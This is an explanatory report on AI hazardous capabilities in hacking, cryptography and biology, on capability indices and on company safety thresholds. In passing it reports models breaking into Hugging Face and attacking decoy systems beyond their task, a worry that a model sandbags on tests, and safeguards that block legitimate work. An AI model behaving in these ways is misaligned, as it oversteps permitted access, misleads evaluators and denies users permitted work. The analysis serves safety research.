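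The cryptographic scheme HAWK had withstood two years of expert review. Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that an AI model, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics. This reduced the work needed to recover a secret key in the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK from the US government's process for choosing new standards.

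Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and published this discovery on 28 July, though it must have made the discovery earlier. Only selected organisations had access to the model between those dates. But the work took days, so someone with access could in principle have done it in April.

Recognising such a discovery can take longer than making it. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers keys. A subtle improvement like the AES result may need human experts to check it, even when it comes with a computer-checked proof, because someone has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

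Older models may also have part of a skill that a newer one gets credit for. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), the security company AISLE gave small, publicly available models the code containing some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased for Mythos Preview, and several identified the flaws. However, AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, and searching a large program for a flaw is often most of the work. The test is good evidence that the ability to recognise these flaws was not new, but not that older models could have found and exploited them alone.

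| What the model could do | Who found it | When they published | The model's availability by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solve many more arithmetic problems with one added sentence | Kojima and colleagues | May 2022 | Public for months |
| Complete an attack on a small network (Kimi K3) | UK and US government testers | July 2026 | Public online for a week |
| Weaken HAWK (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic | July 2026 | Open to selected organisations for 16 weeks |
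| Reach OpenAI's Critical level in hacking (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI | September 2026 | Not yet released |
| Find weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | December 2026 | Not yet released |

These cases cannot show how often developers miss a skill, because the table would not include a skill that nobody has found or that only criminals have found.

### Kimi K3 and weights that nobody can recall

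Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skills. CAISI (2026) published their preliminary results on 23 July.

Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, it did not run arbitrary code, the most serious result, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Three months earlier, no model was known to have done that.

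One success in ten tests is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 22 independent attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone running their own copy of the model could make those attempts without a company closing their account.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the tests. The American models were tested without the safeguards of their public versions. A member of the public might therefore get more help with an attack from Kimi K3 than from a much stronger model that refuses.

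The tests were also incomplete. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their evaluations. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all concern the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. AISI planned to run its usual set of tests once the weights were public.

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, points out that copies on people's own computers lack any guardrails that a provider might apply. A company that discovers a new skill in a model it hosts can block some requests, watch for misuse or take the model offline, but Moonshot can do none of this for copies that other people run. Any better prompts, tools or extra training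 that people develop will also work on those copies, so the July results are a minimum for what attackers might eventually do with them.

Public weights let many more people look for hazardous skills, and defenders can use the model too. But developers have to decide whether to publish based on what they know beforehand. The stakes of that decision are also rising. *Import AI 465* reports that AISI found the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had shrunk in 2026 (Clark, 2026).

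### The cryptography findings

Cryptographic skill is particularly hard to test for, because a model may find something that no human expert knows. Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. RSA, one widely used system, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the computation needed to attack old 1024-bit RSA keys, one for forging signatures and the other for factoring keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) puts the saving at a factor of 3.5. That reduces an attacker's work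 by less than two bits, compared with 26 bits for the smallest version of HAWK, so the research was useful but not a breakthrough against modern keys.

*Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing claims that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA. Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the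 two statements.

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies confirmed that they had made the discoveries. Each company's researchers had come across weaknesses independently while testing models it had not yet released. The weaknesses affect part of the cryptography that internet security relies on. They lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Both plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

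This is the best example so far of companies finding a hazardous skill before release. But outsiders have to take much of it on trust, because the companies did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. Secrecy makes the attacks harder to copy, but it also means people can't tell which systems to replace first. The Rupture Brief points out that the statement leaves unclear whether it covers the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures.

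VandeHei's report for Axios, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), adds that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the danger may depend more on how much anyone spends running current models than on the next model.

### Whether to slow the research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit future work to a small team that coordinates closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The joint statement does not mention a pause. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had been holding back such work since October and that Google had almost stopped its own in November. According to Faisal's summary of the Reuters report,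 *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026), the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research, limit what commercial users could do and give the agency a first look at significant findings.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports withholding the details of a flaw to allow time for fixes, but opposes slowing the research that looks for flaws (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If legitimate researchers stop trying, a flaw stays in use until an adversary finds it, and nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not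 depend on that.

According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work. This is a reason to pause even if the research helps defenders, because adversaries cannot steal an attack that a company has not developed. Whether a pause is better than research therefore depends on whether adversaries are more likely to steal an attack or to find it themselves. A pause helps more if their own models are far behind, while research helps more if they are close and defenders can act on the warning quickly. Early warning is valuable because many organisations take years to replace their cryptography. Even quick replacement would not protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already copied and could decrypt later.

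### Could people have foreseen these skills?

People less worried about surprises can reply that related tests gave plenty of warning. AISI found that models progressed from apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. It described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The warnings about cryptography were also public. On 9 September, Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. That month, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle chips to factor RSA-896, a record for such numbers, 16 days after the previous record. Ivezic (2026) explained in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that 2048-bit keys were still out of reach of ordinary computers. In October, Birch noted that cryptography was absent from the 376 mathematics papers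 OpenAI had just released, and cited reports that AI companies were quietly testing whether their models could break important systems.

Nearly every case here was in a field that researchers already considered dangerous, which is a good reply to the claim that hazardous skills come from nowhere. But knowing which field to watch doesn't tell researchers when a model will reach a particular level. VandeHei reports that the companies told the government their progress was much faster than expected, and two years of expert review had given no sign that HAWK would fall in 60 hours. The correct warnings are also easy to pick out afterwards, and nobody has counted the hazards that were predicted from similar evidence but did not appear.

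A rough forecast may be enough for a company that hosts its own model, because it can test heavily in the fields where it suspects hazardous skills and add restrictions if it finds one later. A developer that publishes weights needs to forecast what people will be able to get the model to do for years, using tools that don't exist yet.

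## Do general capability scores predict specific hazards?

Models that do well on one test usually do well on most others, so a single score can summarise a great deal about a model. People who think danger follows general capability would expect hazardous skills to fit this pattern, in which case developers could use the score to predict them. The published results suggest that a general score helps show when a model needs testing, but not what the tests will find. For example, two OpenAI models released in 2026 were only four points apart on the best-known index, but the newer one was far better at hacking and only slightly better at virology.

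### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them, so a plain average would not work. Epoch instead uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts the theory to AI. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of its safety researchers helped with it.

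Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
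| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the benchmark scores alone. It then sets the scale, which has no maximum, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The method gives each model one number, so if a model does much better on one benchmark than its overall capability implies, the formula treats most of the difference as noise. When the benchmark measures a hazardous skill, that difference may be the most important thing to know about the model.

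### Why one number captures so much

Epoch AI used rank correlation to measure how closely benchmarks agree. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across a set of 15 or 17 benchmarks (Epoch gives both numbers), the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, though it is built from them. The lowest was 0.46, so even some benchmarks included in the index follow it only loosely.

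Researchers often study this agreement with principal component analysis. It looks for the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most, which is the first principal component. A made-up example shows how it works:

| Model | Reasoning | Coding | Biology | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 65 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 85 | 75 | 80 |

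Here the first component gives all three tests equal weight, so it ranks the models in the same order as their average scores. It accounts for 97% of the variation in scores, and the other 3% reflects whether a model is better at coding or at biology. Someone who knew only the averages could guess every score in the table to within five points.

The 97% describes only these four models, and a fifth might not fit the pattern. A model that scored 20 in reasoning, 20 in coding and 90 in biology would average 43, close to model B's average. Anyone who used that 43 to estimate the model's biology score would be 47 points too low.

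### Two studies from 2024

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 language models from 21 families. The first principal component of the models' benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three for about 97%. These three components reflected general capability, reasoning and programming.

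Ruan and colleagues then predicted how well models would do as agents, which have to act over many steps. A formula fitted to weaker models accurately predicted the results of the top 10% of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent test and GPT-4 alone on another. The researchers also predicted four of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and those forecasts held up for models released over the following months. Training compute was a much worse predictor because some developers get more capability from the same compute than others, which is another weakness of compute thresholds.

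These results support the view that danger follows general capability, since simple tests predicted a complex skill. However, the agent predictions covered only two strong models, and the formula used three components, with particular weight on programming, rather than a single general score. The formula also required the weaker models' results on the agent tests. To forecast a hazardous skill this way, a developer would already need a test for it and results from earlier models.

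Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether benchmarks that developers use to show progress on safety really measure general capability. They calculated a general score for 26 chat models from 12 ordinary benchmarks. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation, compared with 78.3% in a separate group of 27 base models, which had no chat training. They then compared the general score with results on safety benchmarks, where a higher score means safer:

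| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ethical violations in text-based games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

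For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and GPQA therefore correlated with general capability at least as strongly as a typical capability test does. The negative figures mean that more capable models tended to behave worse.

Knowledge scores rose with general capability, but scores for good behaviour often did not. A test of virology knowledge probably resembles GPQA, a knowledge test, but a general score may not help predict whether a model will flatter its users or cheat. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that a benchmark fits this pattern without measuring the correlation, because its subject can be misleading. On one test of social bias, the correlation with general capability was 0.77 for questions whose context supplied the answer and −0.37 for ambiguous ones.

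Both studies are dated, because today's leading models are far stronger than any they covered. The wide range of models probably also raised the correlations. The chat models that Ren and colleagues tested ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of the time, and models that far apart in capability score differently on almost any test.

### What remains after general capability

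Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* later found a weaker general factor. In the data behind the index, which then had 39 benchmarks, the first component accounted for only about half the variation. One likely reason is that the newer benchmarks are more varied and include video and computer use as well as text.

Every benchmark had a positive weight in this component, so a model that improved on any of them would get a higher general score. The 12 benchmarks that made up 80% of the weight covered areas such as mathematics, programming, science and games, and none was dedicated to hacking or virology. The component therefore mostly describes how ordinary skills correlate, and researchers have to test separately whether hazardous skills correlate with them.

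The next component separated models good at acting as agents from models good at vision and very hard mathematics. All five models at the agent end were versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The component was barely larger than random data would produce, but it matched what people already believed about Anthropic's priorities.

Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor. One underlying ability might improve everything at once, or developers might work on many unrelated skills separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, but only in the second could someone build an excellent hacking model without building an excellent general one. Epoch considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for separate skills.

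Claude Mythos Preview became expert at hacking although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to hack, which suggests that hacking and programming share much of the same ability. By contrast, targeted training made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A hazard may therefore follow general capability more closely when it relies on skills that developers are already working to improve.

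The leading models can rank differently even on closely related skills. Epoch also publishes versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, while Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. If hacking depends more on programming than on mathematics, the general index could rank these two models in the wrong order for hacking ability.

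### Hacking and virology on the same scale

Epoch's formula can also show how quickly hazardous skills rise with the index. Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162, four points below GPT-6 Astra. If s₁ and s₂ are the two models' scores on a hazard test, and C₁ and C₂ are their scores on the index, the test's slope is:

a = [ln(s₂ / (1 − s₂)) − ln(s₁ / (1 − s₁))] / (C₂ − C₁)

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Slope |
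| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, recent software flaws | About 12% | 39% | 0.39 |
| Irregular's test of complete attacks | 27% | 59% | 0.34 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | About 54% | About 58% | 0.04 |

On this measure, hacking improved roughly eight to ten times as fast as virology for the same gain in general capability. The hacking slopes are also steeper than ARC-AGI's 0.21. Success rose even more abruptly on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened test network, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A rise from 5% to 95% over four points would need a slope of about 1.5, seven times ARC-AGI's.

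Two models from one company are a very small sample, and an error of a point or two in their index scores would change the slopes considerably. But such an error would change every slope by the same proportion, so the contrast between hacking and virology does not depend on exact index scores. It depends more on the hazard tests, which different organisations ran with different methods.

The contrast doesn't disprove a single general ability, because Epoch's formula gives every test its own slope, but it does limit the practical use of the index. Someone who knew only that a new model had gained four points could not have known whether to expect a slight improvement or a threefold one. They would also need each hazard's slope, which they could learn only by testing earlier models for that hazard.

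### GPT-6.2 as a test case

OpenAI released two models together in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's hazard ratings for them. The general scores below come from Artificial Analysis, whose index uses a different scale from Epoch's:

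| Model | General score | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | Critical | High | Below High |

The weaker model matches the stronger one in two hazardous fields and falls behind in a third. Narrow skills could explain this pattern, but so could a single general ability, if OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is harder to reach than the other two. GPT-6 Astra, the September model, fits the second explanation. It has about the same general score as GPT-6.2 Sol, and it was also rated Critical in cybersecurity but below High in self-improvement. For these three models, any general-score cutoff between 57 and 62 would correctly predict the self-improvement rating.

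The ratings are too coarse to show whether general capability scores predict specific hazards. A model that barely reaches a threshold gets the same rating as one that far exceeds it. In July 2026, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, High in both cybersecurity and biology, but their abilities in each area may still have differed.

Biology scores are a finer test, and they fit the general index less well. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, but SecureBio found no distinct step change in its biological capabilities. It improved slightly on the virology test and modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. On a test of evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, a version without safeguards scored 69.8%, down from 72.8%. Claude Opus 5.5,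 with a general score of 59, did about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra on the virology test.

If one general ability determined all these scores, each should have risen at least slightly. A different slope could explain a slow rise but not a fall, although some of the falls are small enough to be chance. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own tests showed a similar pattern, with slightly lower results on the biology tests for the High level and slight progress on those for Critical. He also worries that the model may be recognising tests and deliberately underperforming. If so, the biology scores would understate its ability, and the general index might be a better guide than the hazard tests.

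### What a strong correlation can hide

General scores can correlate strongly with hacking scores across a group of models and still miss a dangerous one, and a single model might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 50 models score 2%, 4% and so on up to 100% on a general test, and each gets the same score on a hacking test, so the correlation is 1. Now add a specialised model that scores 10% on the general test and 100% on hacking. The correlation falls only to 0.91, about the same as the median correlation between Epoch's index and its own benchmarks. A regulator who saw that figure might conclude that the general test was enough, although it ranks one of the two models best at hacking near the bottom.

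Even a strong correlation leaves room for exceptions. If general and hazardous abilities both follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.9, about 1% of models with average general capability will be more than one standard deviation above average in the hazardous skill. With a correlation of 0.73, about 7% will be. Even the lower rate is a concern because developers release hundreds of models.

Highly specialised models are the most likely exceptions. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that they may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field. Some would get no score, because Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. ESM3, a protein-design model, could not take most of the tests.

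Correlations can also be high because everything improves over time. Suppose researchers test four models in each of three years. The average score on two unrelated tests is 20 in the first year, 50 in the second and 80 in the third. Each year, the four models score 5 points above or below the average, one in each possible combination:

| Models compared | Correlation between the two tests |
| --- | --- |
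| The four from any single year | 0 |
| All 12 | 0.96 |

The two skills are linked only because developers improved both. Knowing that a model came from the third year would be enough to predict that it was good at both, but among models from that year, a higher score on one test would not predict a higher score on the other.

Epoch AI's data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A correlation across that period supports a forecast that models in two years will be more dangerous than today's. But a developer deciding which of two new models needs stricter biological safeguards would need the correlation among models of similar age, which could be much lower.

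### Deciding when to test

Morris and colleagues propose treating a rising capability floor as a warning of dangerous peaks. None of these studies tests that proposal directly, because a general index is more like an average than a floor. For general-purpose models, the evidence supports a looser claim, that hazardous skills tend to rise with overall capability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, gained four points on the index and also improved greatly at hacking.

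A rising score is therefore a good reason to run a full set of hazard tests, including in fields where earlier models did badly. Even a small rise would have to trigger the tests, since the jump on Zero Energy came with a gain of only four points. Developers could get more warning by tracking scores in the fields closest to the hazard, much as Ruan and colleagues gave programming extra weight in their formula for predicting agent skills. For hacking, the software engineering version of Epoch's index may be more useful than the general one, though nobody appears to have published a test of this.

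A low or unchanged score is a much weaker reason to skip testing, because a developer might have trained the model on one hazardous field or released a tool that the index cannot measure. The GPT-6.2 system card includes OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index alongside separate tests for each hazardous field.

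## What protects people when the hazard lies in one field?

When a model is dangerous in only one field, people can limit the model or secure whatever an attacker might use it against. AI companies mostly limit their models, by setting a capability threshold for each field and restricting who can use the most hazardous skills. In hacking, restricting access may give defenders four to six months before models that anyone can download catch up. Securing the target takes more people and work, but it helps against every model, including those that no company controls.

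The three views lead to different advice. If narrow skills will cause the first large harms, developers should test each hazardous field separately and add safeguards wherever a model is strong, even if it is weak elsewhere. People who think gaps in competence keep uneven systems safe would try to preserve those gaps by giving models little autonomy and keeping humans in charge, and would check regularly whether a gap has closed. If danger grows with general capability, several hazards may arrive at about the same time, so regulators should examine every highly capable model in all fields.

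Developers now mostly follow the first approach, but they used to rely on the second. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its models' limitations had until then made it confident they were safe to release. It expected models capable of severe harm soon.

### Thresholds for each field

OpenAI sets thresholds in three fields. It includes a field only if there is a plausible route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers must also be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be one that was impossible with the tools of 2021 and that either happens immediately or cannot be remedied.

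| Field | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process through connected equipment without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
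| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables "novice" actors to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI counts only the help a model adds beyond the tools available in 2021. Suppose people succeed 2% of the time with those tools, 5% with last year's models and 6% with a new one. The new model triples their chances by OpenAI's measure, but improves on last year's models by only one percentage point. If the baseline moved with the technology, the danger could grow in steps that are each too small to meet the threshold. "Novice" means anyone with a basic relevant technical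 background, which probably describes a biology graduate better than the near-beginners in the Active Site trial.

When a model reaches the High threshold in a field, OpenAI must meet its High standard for security while developing it. Except in self-improvement, OpenAI must also have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. For cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misaligned actions before large-scale internal use. If a model reaches Critical in any field, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

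Google DeepMind and Anthropic set similar biological thresholds in their early frameworks. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, quotes Google's threshold as the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Anthropic compared the risk with what people could already do using resources such as search engines and textbooks.

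The companies differ more in which fields they cover. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards also apply to models that could help people make nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI has no High or Critical threshold for those weapons. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. The same model could therefore trigger extra safeguards at one company but not at another.

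### What falls between the fields

Transformer's essay on narrow skills gave the example of AI helping a non-expert build a dirty bomb. OpenAI's framework puts that ability in a "research category", which the company studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI says that much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified, so it cannot fully study the risk, and that builders also face large physical barriers. It still trains its models to refuse such requests. Its reasons for not setting a threshold are stronger for nuclear weapons than for dirty bombs, which are much simpler.

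Long-range autonomy is also a research category. It has no threshold of its own, but if a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked field, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. That report can include the claim that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, so the framework still allows the inability argument it was meant to replace.

Karnofsky proposed a threshold for persuasion based on its effect per dollar, such as the number of votes changed, which would account for the cost of reaching people. Simon cites an estimate that AI multiplies the number of voters persuaded per dollar by about 1.3 to 2.1, which is probably well short of the dramatic increase Karnofsky had in mind.

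Code-breaking is also hard to assign to a field. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds describe attacks on software and networks, so they don't clearly cover a model that breaks the mathematics behind a widely used cipher.

Thresholds also don't measure how a model behaves, and a model with a lower hazard rating can misbehave more often. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave two models the hardest tasks from the same hacking test, with decoy systems that they could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests without production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which had the higher rating of Critical, never targeted them. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect such limits, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

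### Restricted access for defenders

Anthropic limited all of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely and restricted only its most advanced hacking abilities. At launch, ordinary users could use it to review code for security flaws but not to write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the fuller abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to other defenders through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue.

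OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit from the model, but it works only if the model recognises and refuses dangerous requests. This is difficult because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. For example, a security team may need a working exploit to test a repair. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it wanted and could interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

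Defenders have used AI to find many software flaws. Mythos Preview alone found thousands of serious ones, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, Chichester, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that government teams were finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. That figure covers flaws found by any means, so it does not show how much either access scheme contributed.

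Finding thousands of flaws may still leave an organisation vulnerable. Suppose its software has 20 flaws that a strong model could find. Defenders fix each one with the same probability, and an attacker who later gets a similar model has a 50% chance of finding each flaw that remains:

| Chance that defenders fix each flaw first | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | Almost 100% |
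| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 99% | 10% |

In this invented example, most of the protection comes from fixing the last few flaws. A fix protects an organisation only once it installs the update.

The main complaint about restricted access is that it leaves everyone else exposed. This is less of a problem for shared software, because a company in the scheme can find a flaw in Linux and everyone can install the repair. But nobody outside a hospital or small firm will look for mistakes in the hospital's own network or the firm's custom software, and such mistakes matter a great deal. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that when AI models reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, they mostly got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Software updates would not have blocked those methods.

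In the same article, Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An organisation may therefore have access to a better model and still be unable to use it.

### Protecting the target

The NCSC's response to the Zero Energy results was to ask organisations to become harder to attack. Peter Haigh set out the case on 1 December in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet its basic security standards. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists its three priorities for technical teams:

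1. Disconnect anything that does not need to be on the internet. Monitor the rest continuously, and install security updates "within hours (rather than days)".
2. Replace or remove old internet-facing systems that staff cannot scan, update or monitor. Until then, assume that an attacker may already be inside.
3. Strengthen the rest of the network with better login security, tested backups and practice at responding to attacks.

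The agency also believes any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, so organisations may need to reconsider weaknesses they had decided to tolerate.

The NCSC acknowledges that none of this advice is new, but recent attacks suggest that it works. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the agency had seen AI-driven attacks increase since September. The attackers used software designed for security testing, with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and standard precautions could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. Restricting Mythos Preview or Astra would have done little to stop attackers using open models.

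These attacks are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them, at least until someone builds tools that prioritise stealth. But detection helps only if somebody responds, and some organisations cannot install an update within hours without risking a failure in equipment they depend on.

Other fields have partial equivalents. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous DNA, and governments can prepare for pandemics. OpenAI's framework commits the company to supporting pandemic preparation if a model reaches the Critical level in biology. Both measures help whether the threat comes from a novice, an expert or an accident, but protecting a population from a new virus takes longer than updating a server.

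### Removing hazardous knowledge

A more direct approach is to remove the hazardous knowledge from the model. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or train a finished model to lose it, which researchers call unlearning. Ideally, the model would keep its other abilities. Removal would also protect against misuse of models that people run on their own computers.

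Filtering is currently harder to undo than unlearning, because further training may restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Researchers are trying to develop unlearning methods that survive deliberate tampering, and tests that show whether the knowledge is really gone. Even successful removal may not help if the model can look up the missing information or an operator can supply it.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also works better for facts than for skills. A developer might filter out details about a few dangerous viruses without making the model much worse at most other work. Hacking is harder to remove because it can come from general skills, as it did when Mythos Preview became good at it through improvements in coding and reasoning. Removing the material that teaches a model to find security flaws could also make it worse at writing secure software. If dangerous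 abilities come from general capability, removal will become less effective as models get better at working out what they weren't taught.

### How much time these protections buy

Restricted access protects people only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. KBY Technologies cites AISI reporting that suggests models with public weights are four to six months behind the leading ones. If so, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, might be available to anyone between March and May 2027. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability sometime that year.

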